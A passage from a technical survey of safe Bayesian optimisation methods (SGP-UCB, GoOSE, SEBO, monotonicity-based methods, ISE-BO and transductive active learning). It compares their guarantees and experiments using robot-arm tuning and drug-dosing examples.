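With n = 20, c = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, that requires more than 120 trials in total. With only 100 trials, the patient would do better without the expansion, even though expanding would lead to a better final treatment.

Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, call expansion "purely explorative" and warn that it may require many very poor trials. Expanding first can therefore build up a large regret before optimisation begins. They prove that regret can grow more slowly than the number of trials if at least one variable has a monotonic effect on safety, as drug dose often does on toxicity.

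Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, designed their two-phase algorithm, SGP-UCB, for cumulative regret. Its first phase tries settings at random from the safe seeds for T′ trials and makes no attempt to work outwards from them. Its second phase certifies settings by the GP lower bound and runs GP-UCB among them. With high probability, the total regret is at most

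F·T′ + √(C·T·β²γ)

where F is a limit on the gap between any two values of f, and C is the constant from SafeOpt's theorem. The first term is the price of learning about safety, during which the search makes no attempt to choose good settings. The second grows more slowly than T for smooth kernels, so the average regret tends to zero.

The first phase must last until S is certain to contain the target x*, the best setting whose clearance is at least h + ε. This happens once σ_g(x*) is at most ε/2β. Trials at the seeds must therefore be enough to estimate the clearance at x*, which may be far away. This is possible only if the safety function is simple or there are many seeds. A linear function of two gains needs two suitable seeds, and a quadratic needs six. The squared exponential kernel needs many more, in proportion to (d + log(T/ε))^d for d gains. But the search can reach safe regions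 that a stepwise search cannot, because the model extends across the gaps between them.

On a finite grid, combining the two StageOpt proofs gives a regret bound of the same form, with the length of the first stage replacing T′ and regret measured against the reachable optimum. This bound needs only one seed, but it includes the worst-case number of expansion trials, which is enormous.

Amani and colleagues compared the algorithms over 500 trials on random sets of 100 settings, averaging over 30 runs. They ended the first phase of both two-phase methods after 20 trials without growth, or after 100 trials at most. With 1 to 10 safe seeds, SGP-UCB did poorly because it could not learn enough to expand the safe set. With 11 to 20, StageOpt did better than SGP-UCB on average. With 21 to 25, SGP-UCB had lower regret than both StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC, whose reachable sets did not include the global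 safe optimum. GP-UCB without a first phase had almost linear regret in every case. SGP-UCB therefore did best only when more than a fifth of the settings were known to be safe beforehand, but an engineer tuning the arm may know of only one safe setting.

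## Expanding only where a better optimum could lie

SafeOpt and StageOpt classify a certified setting as an expander regardless of what values the objective might take beyond the safe set. The ES² stopping rule accounts for those values, but it can only stop expansion altogether, so one promising setting outside S keeps expansion going in every direction.

In the seven-point example, suppose the upper bounds on f are 1.2 at point 0 and 2.1 at point 6, the two points outside S. Since f is already known to be at least 1.5 at point 3, point 6 might be the best point, but point 0 cannot be. A trial at point 1 can help certify only point 0. Yet point 1 counts as an expander, like point 5, and StageOpt would try point 1 next after an unclear reading at point 5.

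The waste tends to grow with the number of variables. A safe stretch of a line has two ends, while a safe square of 15 × 15 settings has 56 settings on its edge. The best setting may lie beyond a few of these or none. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) object that SafeOpt and StageOpt treat expansion as a substitute for the real goal. They show a run in which StageOpt keeps measuring near the safety limit even though the maximum is already in the safe set. Tokmak and colleagues' 2026 algorithm still uses undirected expansion, because it is based on SafeOpt's two lists.

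One repair is to count x as an expander only if it could certify some x' whose upper bound on f is at least the best guaranteed value in S. In the example, this leaves only point 5. The rule is too strict in general, because the search may have to certify a poor setting before it can certify a good one. If the line continued to the left and point −1 might reach 2.5, the search would probably have to certify point 0 first, even though point 0 is useless in itself.

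### How GoOSE works

Turchetta and colleagues propose GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) as a solution. An ordinary optimiser that does not account for safety, such as GP-UCB, picks a promising setting as a target, and GoOSE looks for safe trials that could certify that target as safe.

The method maintains two sets. The pessimistic set is the safe set S, which grows by the usual Lipschitz rule. The optimistic set O contains every setting that the search might still be able to certify. It starts as a copy of S and gains every x' for which some x already in O satisfies

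u(x) − L·d(x, x') − ε ≥ h

where u is the upper bound on the safety function. GoOSE applies each rule repeatedly until its set stops growing. For S this can save rounds. On a chain of m settings where each lower bound is enough to certify the next setting, an earlier method that took one step per round needed m − 1 rounds, and GoOSE needs one.

The search then runs as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes a target x* from O.
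2. If x* is in S, GoOSE tries it, passes the result to the optimiser and returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings in O by how useful they are for reaching x*. It takes the highest-ranked ones that a certified setting could certify directly, ignoring certified settings whose safety interval is already no wider than ε.
4. Among the certified settings that could do this, it tries the one with the widest safety interval.
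5. It updates S and O. If x* has dropped out of O, it returns to step 1 for a new target, and otherwise to step 2.

The ranking in step 3 lets GoOSE approach the target through intermediate settings. Turchetta and colleagues link neighbouring settings in a graph, give each link a weight, and rank a setting by the path through O from it to the target with the lowest total weight. The weight can be a distance, or it can be low for settings that are informative about the target. If no certified setting can reach the target directly, GoOSE tries to certify the nearest setting on the way. If every setting has the same rank, the expansion step becomes undirected again.

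#### The seven points again

With ε = 0.1, point 0 is not in O, because 1.0 − 1 − 0.1 is negative. Point 1 was an expander only because of a tie, and any positive ε breaks that tie. Raising the upper bound at point 1 from 1.0 to 1.2 gives a fairer test, because point 0 is then in O.

GP-UCB proposes point 6, which has the highest upper bound on f. Only point 5 could certify it, so GoOSE tries point 5. If the reading is good and narrows the interval there to [1.05, 1.3], point 6 is certified and GoOSE tries it next. If the reading is poor and gives [0.4, 0.9], point 6 drops out of O and GP-UCB proposes point 3. If the reading is unclear and gives [0.6, 1.2], GoOSE tries point 5 again, whereas StageOpt would move to point 1. GP-UCB never proposes point 0, because its upper bound of 1.2 is below point 3's lower bound.

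#### Why the search for a target ends

The accuracy ε prevents GoOSE from pursuing a target forever. If the safety interval at a certified setting x is at most ε wide, then u(x) − ε is at most l(x), so x also certifies every setting it adds to O. Once GoOSE has measured every relevant setting this accurately, O contains nothing beyond S, and the target is in both sets or in neither.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the two sets meet in this way after a limited number of safety trials. The limit is almost the same as SafeOpt's, C|R|β²γ/ε², and holds for any ranking, so the theorem does not show that directing the expansion saves trials. (Their β is B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)), whose noise term is about 2.8 times Chowdhury and Gopalan's.) GoOSE can stop far short of the limit if the optimiser never proposes the remaining settings,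 but the theorem does not establish how often that happens.

The proof uses the kernel distance √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x') + k(x', x')). With this distance, the norm bound B is a valid Lipschitz constant, so the engineer doesn't need a separate L. After the arm's first run, the certified circle has a radius of 0.49, compared with 0.48 using ordinary distance.

The optimiser's own guarantees also still hold. If the setting with the highest upper bound in O turns out to be safe, it also has the highest upper bound in any subset of O that contains it. GP-UCB therefore chooses the same targets it would have chosen if the final safe set had been known from the start. The safety trials are extra runs. On the arm, every run measures tracking error as well as clearance, so the engineer can give GP-UCB the results of the safety trials too.

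### What the GoOSE experiments show

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 functions drawn from a GP on a line of 200 settings and 10 drawn on a 25 × 25 grid, with a noise level of 0.01. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than the others', and its lead was clearer on the grid, where more of the safe set's edge was irrelevant. They report these results only as curves, over about 30 trials on the line and 50 on the grid.

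This test favoured GoOSE in two ways because the objective was also the safety function. First, the settings near the safety limit were the worst safe settings, so trying them added heavily to the average regret of SafeOpt and StageOpt. Second, any setting with a high value was safe. GP-UCB could still propose an unsafe target by mistake, but that target could not be excellent, whereas a pair of gains for the arm can be both excellent and unsafe.

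The theorem does not cover the version they tested, because that version used GP bounds in place of the Lipschitz rule and fixed β at 3. Their notation is also inconsistent. Their definition of the intervals multiplies σ by β, but the theorem multiplies it by √β. Under the theorem's convention, the multiplier would be about 1.7.

They also tested GoOSE on finding safe paths, where the destination is fixed and no optimiser is necessary. On 800 random grid worlds, GoOSE found a first safe path with 2.5 times fewer measurements than SMDP, an undirected method. They then simulated a rover on terrain from 16 places on Mars, with four pairs of start and destination on each map. The rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 25°. SEO, the other method in the comparison, also heads for the destination but may fail to find a path that exists. The results below are relative to SMDP:

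| Measure | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travel while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

This is good evidence that directing expansion towards a target helps when the target is known. Tuning the arm is harder, because the target is a guess that may change after any trial. SEO also required much less travel, which shows that reducing measurements and reducing travel are separate aims, though GoOSE's ranking could take travel into account.

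*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the scheme to robots whose moves have random outcomes. It picks uncertain safe states near the target in the same way, but plans each route so that the robot can still return safely, and replans when the next move would take the robot outside the region from which it can do so.

### Projecting a promising setting onto the edge

Chan, Paulson and Mesbah (2023), in *Safe Explorative Bayesian Optimization*, propose a simpler way to give expansion a direction. Their method, SEBO, normally stays inside S. For a problem with h = 0, it picks the setting that maximises

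u_f(x) + τ·log l_g(x)

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the lower bound on safety approaches zero, which keeps the search away from the edge of the safe set. The weight τ determines how strong this effect is.

When the standard deviation of f at the chosen setting is no more than a tolerance ε, a trial there would reveal little, and SEBO expands instead:

1. It replaces l_g with u_g in the formula and finds the best setting that might be safe.
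2. It finds the certified setting closest to that one, which lies on the edge of S if the promising setting is outside.
3. Within a small radius b of this edge setting, it tries the edge setting where the safety functions are most uncertain.

In the seven-point example, the optimistic formula would select point 6 if τ were small, and the closest certified point to it is 5, so SEBO and GoOSE would choose the same expander. They would do so at different times, because GoOSE measures point 5 as soon as point 6 looks best, while SEBO first measures the most promising point inside S until the uncertainty about its value is low enough.

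Every trial comes from S, so SEBO is safe as long as its intervals are valid. Chan and colleagues do not prove that it finds the reachable optimum, and the projection can fail. For example, if the arm's safe set is shaped like a horseshoe and the promising gains lie across the gap, the closest certified pair may border a region where clearance is too low, while the only safe route goes around the end. Further trials at that pair may hardly change the upper bound at the distant target, so SEBO can keep choosing the same target and projecting it onto the same part of the edge. GoOSE would instead search for a path through O.

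In a simulation, SEBO tuned five parameters of the controller for a plasma jet that warms a patient's skin. It had 30 two-minute treatments, and the skin had to stay below 45 °C. SEBO stayed within the limit and certified a larger region as safe than the same method without expansion, which remained near its starting point and broke the limit twice. Another version, which tried the optimistic targets directly, explored widely but broke the limit several times.

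This is weak evidence for SEBO. Chan and colleagues deliberately gave the standard method parameter values that they call "poor", and they did not compare SEBO with SafeOpt. Their intervals extended only about 0.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. At a setting whose lower bound is exactly at the limit, that leaves about a 35% chance of violation under the model, so the guarantee explains little of SEBO's lack of violations. The constraint was also uninformative. It summed the squared excesses above 45 °C, which gives zero for every safe treatment, so a safe trial does not show how close the skin came to the limit.

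### When safety changes steadily in one variable

Sometimes the engineer knows in advance which changes increase the risk. In a drug trial, for example, toxicity usually rises with dose. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) studies a function f(s, x) that never falls as s rises, where s could be the dose and x the patient's age. A setting is safe if f is at most h. The aim is to get as close to h as possible without exceeding it, as when doctors look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The lowest value, s = 0, must be safe for every x.

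Their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, has two steps:

1. For each x, find the highest s at which the upper bound u(s, x) equals h.
2. Among these settings, try the one with the largest standard deviation.

(If the upper bound is above h at every dose for some x, the candidate for that x is s = 0.)

The algorithm doesn't need a list of expanders, because every candidate is already on the edge of the safe set. It doesn't need a list of potential maximisers either, because f rises with s, so the highest certified dose for a given x is also the best certified dose. A trial there measures how good the dose is and, if the upper bound falls below h, allows a higher one. Safe-UCB got stuck because values near the safety limit were low, but in this problem they are highest there.

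The same argument gives a much better bound on the number of trials. At each candidate the upper bound is h, so the true value is at most one interval width w below h. M-SafeUCB picks the widest interval, so in any round all the other candidates are at least as close to h as this width guarantees. The information limit from SafeOpt's proof still applies, and after T trials at least one round must have had

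w ≤ √(Cβ²γ / T)

In that round the search had found the whole safety limit to within w. The proof doesn't restart when the safe set grows, so its bound doesn't depend on the number of settings. With the figures used earlier for the arm (β = 5, γ = 20, σ = 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.1), the bound is about 87,000 trials, compared with 87 million in SafeOpt's theorem for 1,000 reachable settings. Both are too many to run in practice, but the difference shows how much of SafeOpt's bound comes from the restarts.

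Monotonicity also removes unsafe gaps. For each x, the safe doses form an unbroken range starting at zero, so a continuous search can reach all of them. The engineer could get the same benefit for the arm by adding a cap on motor torque as a third variable. At zero torque the arm doesn't move, whatever the gains. If clearance falls steadily as the cap rises, the search can start in the second stable region with a very low cap, without crossing the unstable band at full torque.

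In a simulated dose-finding trial, M-SafeUCB, SafeOpt and a method that always tries the most uncertain safe setting all stayed safe and found the safe region about equally well. M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret. On a pendulum task, SafeOpt closely matched M-SafeUCB but needed far more computing time, partly because it had to find expanders. Losalka and Scarlett say they did not set out to beat the other methods, and the results mainly support their claim that explicit expanders are unnecessary under this assumption.

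#### Adding a separate objective

The shortcut fails if safety is monotone but the objective is not. For example, a drug can be most effective at a middle dose rather than the highest safe one. Losalka and Scarlett (2024) therefore reintroduce expanders, with a test for whether expanding the safe set could lead to a better optimum.

Take an edge dose where the upper bound on toxicity g is h and the interval is w_g wide. Toxicity there could be as low as h − w_g. If it rises by at least L′ per unit of dose, it must reach h within a further w_g/L′. If the benefit f can rise by at most L_f per unit of dose, the edge dose is worth expanding from only when

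u_f + (L_f / L′)·w_g > the best guaranteed value of f

Suppose the best guaranteed value is 1.5, and an edge dose has u_f = 1.0 and w_g = 0.4. With L_f = 1 and L′ = 2, expanding from this dose could reach a value of at most 1.2, which is below 1.5, so the dose is not an expander. With L′ = 0.5, it could reach 1.8, so the dose is worth testing.

The ratio L_f/L′ also provides a principled way to address the scaling problem in SafeOpt-MC. Multiplying the uncertainty about safety by this ratio gives the most that f could gain from resolving it, in the units of f. Losalka and Scarlett obtain a tighter regret bound when they weight the safety intervals this way, but they prefer the unweighted rule in practice because it depends less on two constants that the user may not know. L′ is the harder of the two to justify because many toxicity curves flatten at high doses. As L′ approaches zero, the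 test stops excluding anything and the regret bound becomes useless.

The M-SafeOpt algorithm made no unsafe choices in a simulated trial of two drugs or on a test function with three peaks. It spent most of its evaluations near the best settings, while SafeOpt-MC kept measuring parts of the safety limit that didn't matter. However, SafeOpt-MC did well when scored only on the best setting found for each x. The GoOSE comparison also used average regret, which counts every evaluation, so the case for directed expansion is stronger when the quality of every evaluation matters than when only the final answer does.

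### When direction helps, and when a target misleads

Directing expansion towards promising settings can save trials only if the model already rules out a better optimum at some settings outside S, which it usually doesn't early in a run. Far from every trial, the upper bound on f is β prior standard deviations, or 5.26 with the rigorous β for the arm, so every direction looks promising. If the same kernel and norm bound B = 2 apply to f, the engineer can cap the upper bounds at 2, because a function with norm at most 2 never exceeds 2. Even then, an untested region looks better than a guaranteed 1.5. Directing expansion helps most when f changes slowly relative to the size of the safe set, because trials inside S then reveal a good deal about f outside it.

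A target can look excellent but be impossible to certify as safe. Suppose GP-UCB proposes gains in the arm's second stable region, beyond the unstable band. GoOSE drops the target only when no chain of optimistic steps leads to it. A single gap anywhere in the band keeps the target in O, so GoOSE may have to establish that the whole band is impassable. One misleading target can then take nearly as many evaluations as expanding in every direction. The random-function test was unlikely to show this because it used the same function for the objective and the safety constraint. Restricting the optimiser to S would avoid misleading targets, but the search could then get stuck as Safe-UCB does.

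Concentrating on one target also delays other work. Suppose the true value at point 5 is 1.05, barely enough to certify point 6. GoOSE has to narrow the interval at point 5 to about ±0.05 before it can accept or reject the target. With a noise level of 0.1, this takes about 16 trials for β = 2 and about 100 for β = 5. SafeOpt would leave point 5 after a few trials to compare points 3 and 4, so it would have a better answer if the budget ran out first. An engineer with 30 trials could limit the trials per target, but GoOSE would then no longer be guaranteed to reach every worthwhile setting.

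### When the user also wants a map

With undirected expansion, SafeOpt-MC eventually covers the whole reachable set, so the engineer gets a map of which gains are safe as well as the best setting. A directed search leaves this map unfinished wherever f looks poor. Losalka and Scarlett saw this in M-SafeOpt, whose estimated safety limit stayed well short of the true one in places where expansion could not improve the result.

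The unexplored parts of the safe set matter if the objective may change. If the arm's customer later cares more about quiet motion than accurate tracking, the best gains may lie in a direction that the first search ignored. The earlier clearance readings are still valid, so the engineer can resume from the existing safe set with a new objective, but will need further trials to expand it. The full safe set also matters when someone else will choose the settings later, as when doctors need the highest tolerable dose for every age group. M-SafeUCB suits that case because it finds the whole limit while keeping its trials near that limit.

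GoOSE can also produce a map if the engineer replaces GP-UCB with an optimiser that proposes the settings in O where safety is most uncertain. Mapping then becomes the goal, so GoOSE loses most of what it saved by ignoring poor directions.

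## Scoring both kinds of point by information gained

GoOSE uses the objective to choose a direction, but like SafeOpt and StageOpt, it picks among its candidates by the width of their intervals. A wide interval for a setting means that the model's prediction for that setting is uncertain. The engineer wants to know which untried settings are safe and how good the best one is, and width is only a proxy for that information.

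### Where width misleads

Interval width is most misleading when measurement noise differs between settings. Suppose the arm has two certified pairs of gains, one well damped with a noise level of 0.1 and one close to instability with a noise level of 1. The model's standard deviation for clearance is 0.5 at both, so with β = 2 both intervals are 2.0 wide and SafeOpt ranks them equally.

One run narrows the interval to 0.39 at the damped pair but only to 1.79 at the erratic pair, where reaching 0.39 would take 100 runs. SafeOpt keeps returning to the erratic pair because the interval there stays wide, although each run gives very little information.

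SafeOpt's convergence proof uses the formula ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/σ²) for the information gained from one run. For the clearance, this gives 1.63 units at the damped pair and only 0.11 at the erratic one. If the noise is the same everywhere, the formula increases with σ(x), so a trial gives the most information about a setting's own value at the setting with the widest interval.

Even then, that value may not matter. At an expander, the engineer cares about clearance mainly for what it implies about the uncertified settings beyond the edge. Two expanders with equally wide intervals can differ greatly in how informative they are about those settings, because one may be strongly correlated with them and the other hardly at all.

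### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "no" with probability p, it is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A question with even odds has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The entropy falls to 0.33 at p = 0.1 and 0.06 at p = 0.01, and it is zero when the answer is certain.

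The mutual information between a reading y and a question Q is the average drop in entropy that the reading brings:

I(y; Q) = H(Q) − E[H(Q | y)]

The average covers all the readings possible under the model, so a program can compute it before the trial. A single reading can increase the uncertainty, for example by casting doubt on a setting that looked safe, but on average a reading never increases it. Mutual information is also symmetric, so a reading provides as much information about Q as the answer to Q would provide about the reading. Both algorithms below use this symmetry to simplify their calculations.

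### Information about whether another setting is safe

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* applies this idea to both aims of a safe search. Its algorithm, ISE-BO, computes two scores for every certified setting x. The first, called ISE, is the most that a trial at x could reveal about whether some other setting z is safe:

ISE(x) = max over z of I(y at x; is g(z) ≥ h?)

The setting z can be inside or outside S, but the settings whose safety is most uncertain are usually outside it. The method needs no Lipschitz constant, because the GP's correlations determine how much evaluating x reveals about z.

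The exact average over readings has no closed form, so the researchers approximate the entropy. Let m = μ(z)/σ(z), with the threshold h at 0, and let c = 1/(π log 2), which is about 0.46. Before the trial, the entropy is roughly

log 2 · exp(−c·m²)

The approximation is very accurate. It gives 0.438 nats at one standard deviation from the threshold, where the true value is 0.437, and 0.110 nats at two standard deviations, where the true value is 0.109.

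Let v = σ²(x) be the variance at x before the trial and ρ the correlation between g(x) and g(z). The expected entropy after the trial is then

log 2 · √[(σ² + v(1 − ρ²)) / D] · exp(−c·m²·(σ² + v)/D), where D = σ² + v(1 + (2c − 1)ρ²)

The score is the difference between the two entropies. If the mean at z is exactly at the threshold, both exponentials equal 1, so only the square root matters. With v = 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, the square root is √(0.200/0.944) = 0.46. The trial is then expected to remove 54% of the 0.69 nats, or 0.37 nats. With a correlation of 0.3, the square root is 0.96 and the expected reduction is only 0.03 nats.

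The table adds two variations, all with v = 1:

| Mean at z | Correlation | Noise variance | Entropy before | Expected entropy after | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the threshold | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| at the threshold | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| at the threshold | 0.9 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| two standard deviations below | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

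More noise lowers the score even if v, and therefore the width of the interval at x, stays the same. A setting that is almost certainly unsafe also attracts few trials, because little doubt remains about it.

The formula contains m only as a square, so settings two standard deviations above and below the threshold get the same score. Confirming that a doubtful setting is unsafe therefore counts as much as confirming that a promising one is safe, although only the second enlarges S.

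This score is also mismatched with the certificate. With the arm's rigorous β of 5.26, the GP bound does not yet certify a setting whose mean is four standard deviations above the threshold. But the entropy of that setting's safety is only about 0.0004 nats, so learning more about it adds almost nothing to the ISE score, which favours settings whose safety is more doubtful. The problem doesn't arise with the customary β = 2, because the GP bound then certifies a setting while the entropy of its safety is still 0.11 nats.

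### Information about the best value

The second score comes from max-value entropy search (MES), which Wang and Jegelka introduced in 2017 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It measures how much information a trial at x would give about f*, the highest value of the objective, rather than about the setting where that value occurs.

The calculation uses symmetry. If the engineer somehow learned f*, the value at x could no longer be above it, so the upper tail of the normal distribution at x would disappear. The more probability that tail contains, the more a trial at x reveals about f*. With θ = (f* − μ(x))/σ(x), the score is the average over plausible values of f* of

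θφ(θ)/(2Φ(θ)) − log Φ(θ)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A program estimates the average by drawing values of f* from the model. For a single draw above the mean at x, the score falls as θ rises, so the best trial is where the mean is the fewest standard deviations below f*.

In the seven-point example, suppose β = 2 and the drawn value of f* is 1.8:

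| Point | Interval | θ | Information about f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.2, 1.0] | 6.0 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | [0.2, 1.45] | 3.1 | 0.006 |
| 3 | [1.5, 1.9] | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | [1.0, 1.8] | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | [0.3, 1.4] | 3.5 | 0.002 |

MES picks point 3, which has the narrowest interval of the five. Among the potential maximisers, SafeOpt would choose point 4 because its interval is twice as wide, but a value of 1.8 at point 4 would be two standard deviations from its predicted mean.

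The formula has no noise term, so in this form only the safety score takes account of noise that varies between settings.

### Taking the larger of the two

ISE-BO tries the certified setting with the highest single score of either kind:

next x = the setting in S that maximises max(ISE(x), MES(x))

This method doesn't build the sets M and G. If the MES score at point 3 is 0.32, a trial that would gain 0.37 nats of information about the safety of a setting outside the safe set would be run before point 3, but one that would gain only 0.03 nats would be run after it.

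Neither score works well alone. MES gives point 5 a score of 0.002, so a search that used only MES inside S would skip the one trial that could certify point 6, much as Safe-UCB does. In the paper's example run, the best setting lies beyond the right-hand edge of the safe set. The objective looks poor at that edge, so MES samples at the left-hand edge instead and the safe set does not expand to the right. ISE does not use f at all, so it can keep sampling at the edge even when that does not help find the maximum, as StageOpt's first stage does.

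Measuring both scores in nats avoids most of the scaling problem in SafeOpt-MC. If the engineer changes the units of tracking error and rescales the GP and the noise level to match, neither score changes. Their ranges also match, because the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most 0.69 nats and the MES score has the same ceiling whenever f* is above the mean at x. The researchers still say the comparison works best when f and g share the same scale, so it is sensible to standardise both functions first.

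The two kinds of information are not equally useful, although ISE-BO measures them in the same unit. Learning whether a pair of gains is safe scores as highly as learning the same amount about f*, even when that pair has no chance of being optimal. ISE-BO therefore expands in every direction, as SafeOpt does, and has no equivalent of GoOSE's targets.

### What ISE-BO guarantees

The original definition of the reachable set can't be used without a Lipschitz constant. The researchers instead define the reachable set as the settings that the GP bound must eventually certify. Starting from the seed, they repeatedly add every setting that all GPs with valid intervals and uncertainty of at most ε inside the current set would certify, until the set stops growing.

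This recovers a guarantee of full exploration, which the hypothetical-measurement version of SafeOpt lacks, but partly by redefining which points count as reachable. In the earlier example of the arm on a grid with 0.3 spacing, the GP bound could never certify the seed's neighbours, so the reachable set under the new definition is just the seed. A search that never leaves the seed therefore satisfies the guarantee.

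On a finite grid, a search that uses ISE alone certifies all of this reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs at most Nε times as many trials as there are truly safe settings. The proof uses the same restart argument as SafeOpt's, but Nε is much larger. It is inversely proportional to a quantity containing exp(−cM²/v), where v is the variance that may remain and M is a constant. With M = 1 and v = 0.01, this exponential is about 10⁻²⁰. The bound is so large because a setting far from the threshold has almost no entropy left to remove, even while its variance is still noticeable.

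A second theorem covers a modified version of the combined rule, which replaces the MES score with σ²(x)/(φ₀ − μ(x))², where φ₀ is a fixed number above every mean. This is 1/θ² with φ₀ in place of f*. When MES is used alone with a single value of f*, the two versions rank settings identically. The combined rule, however, takes the larger of the MES and ISE scores, so replacing the MES score with a different value can change which setting is chosen. At θ = 1, the MES score is 0.32 and its replacement is 1. The theorem therefore covers a rule that favours optimisation more than the proposed rule does. The appendix heading also labels the proofs "not polished".

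### How ISE-BO performed

In the first experiment, each algorithm ran for 100 trials on each of 50 pairs of functions drawn from a two-dimensional GP. ISE-BO and SafeOpt reached similar regret. This version of SafeOpt used the GP bound to certify settings as safe and a Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. MES restricted to the safe set did very badly. When one function served as both objective and constraint, however, restricted MES did about as well as the other two, because the edge of the safe set was then often a promising place to look for the optimum too. ISE-BO and SafeOpt had the same low rate of unsafe trials, while unrestricted MES broke the constraint hundreds of times as often.

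ISE-BO had an advantage over SafeOpt on a one-dimensional function designed to be difficult. The seed was at 0, with a local peak at −2.5. The best reachable value lay on the other side, beyond a stretch from 0 to 2.3 where the function came very close to the safety threshold, so the search had to measure that stretch accurately before it could go further. Over 50 runs, ISE-BO explored the local peak and then crossed the stretch. SafeOpt took longer when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low. This is good evidence for removing the constant, but weaker evidence about how the two methods compare when SafeOpt's constant is well chosen.

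ISE-BO's gain was clearest when noise varied across the space. The researchers built functions of four and six variables with two equally good peaks on opposite sides of the seed, and gave the two halves of the space different noise levels. In 30 runs per function, ISE-BO certified settings further from the seed and had lower regret than two methods modelled on StageOpt. Those methods tried both halves about equally often and got stuck closer to the seed. All three used a simplified search along random lines to handle the number of variables.

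On a simulated rotary pendulum with two gains to tune, ISE-BO and SafeOpt again performed about equally over 30 runs. So the paper's general claim that ISE-BO needs fewer trials than SafeOpt holds for uneven noise and badly chosen Lipschitz constants. On the ordinary problems, ISE-BO's extra calculation gave no clear improvement.

### One target instead of two lists

*Transductive Active Learning* removes the comparison between two scores. Transductive learning means learning about particular places of interest, which may be places where no measurement is possible. In a safe search, the places of interest are all the settings that might still be the safe optimum, whether or not they are certified:

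A = {x : u_g(x) ≥ h and u_f(x) ≥ max l_f(x') over all x' in S}

The subscripts show which function each bound is for. This is the test for potential maximisers, applied to every setting that might be safe. The algorithm, ITL, then chooses the certified setting that reveals most about the function throughout A:

next x = the setting in S that maximises I(f_A; y at x)

where f_A stands for the values at all settings in A together. (If safety is a separate function, the search has to learn its values in A as well.) A trial can score well by measuring a certified maximiser or by reducing doubt about an uncertified one, so optimisation and expansion serve a single purpose.

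For a GP, symmetry gives a simple formula:

I(f_A; y at x) = ½ log[(σ²(x) + σ²) / (σ²(x | A) + σ²)]

Here σ²(x | A) is the variance that would remain at x if the values throughout A were known. If x is in A, this variance is zero, and the score is the information that the trial gives about the value at x. ITL therefore ranks certified maximisers with equal noise by width, as SafeOpt does. For a setting outside A, the score counts only the part of its uncertainty that knowing the values in A would remove.

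In the seven-point example, with the upper bounds from the previous section (1.2 at point 0 and 2.1 at point 6), A is {3, 4, 6}. ITL may try any of points 1 to 5. With β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, point 4 scores 0.80 and point 3 scores 0.35. Point 5 is not in A, but it lies between points 4 and 6, which are both in A. It would score 1.07 if the values at the points in A completely determined its value, and it scores higher than point 4 if they would explain more than about 91% of its variance. Otherwise ITL tries point 4 first. Point 0 is not in A, so helping to certify it adds nothing to a point's score.

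ITL measures information about values, whereas ISE measures information about a yes-or-no answer. For a single target with v = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the ITL score is 0.81 nats at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.05 nats at 0.3. These scores don't depend on the mean at the target. The readings affect ITL's choice only by changing which settings are in S and A.

#### What it can learn from inside the safe set

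Safe trials cannot remove all doubt about an uncertified setting. Some would remain even if the function were known exactly throughout S, and the researchers call this the irreducible uncertainty. Suppose the arm's safe set contained only the seed. At gains one length scale away, the standard deviation for clearance would start at 1 and fall to 0.797 after the first run. Unlimited further runs at the seed would lower it only to 0.795, so the engineer would learn almost nothing more without a larger safe set.

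The researchers prove that, for a fixed S and A, the variance at every target falls to its irreducible level. The excess over that level shrinks at least as fast as a constant times γ′/√n after n trials, where γ′ is the most information that n trials in S can give about A. A small target set can make γ′ much smaller than the usual γ, which is the theoretical case for directing the search. The proof assumes that trials have diminishing returns, meaning that a trial never reveals more after other trials than it would have before them. The assumption holds exactly when S lies inside A, which is rarely true in a safe search, and the researchers use an approximate version of it for other cases.

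They use this to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the returned setting is within ε of the reachable optimum after some finite number of trials. The guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant and extends to continuous domains.

#### How directed it is in practice

The researchers criticise ISE-BO, like SafeOpt, for undirected expansion, but their own target set only partly avoids the problem. The safety of some settings just outside S will always be uncertain, and because the search cannot try them, it often cannot rule out a high objective value there either. These settings stay in A and form a ring around the truly safe region. In the researchers' illustration, a two-dimensional problem with a safe "island" in an unsafe "ocean", ITL expanded about as evenly as SafeOpt over the first 100 trials.

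A variant of ITL weights each target by its probability of being the safe optimum. On the island, it concentrated on the promising side, as GoOSE did. It can neglect an unlikely target that turns out to be the best, and the researchers found that the better version depends on the task. Max-value entropy search is a special case of ITL with random targets of this kind.

#### Comparisons with the other rules

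The main tests were a one-dimensional function, the island problem and a simulated quadcopter whose controller had to be tuned without a crash. The researchers averaged the regret over 10 runs for each artificial problem and 25 for the quadcopter. They compared ITL with several rivals:

| Rival | Result against ITL |
|---|---|
| SafeOpt, even with the true Lipschitz constant | much slower on the line and the quadcopter |
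| SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant | expanded inefficiently, above all on the line |
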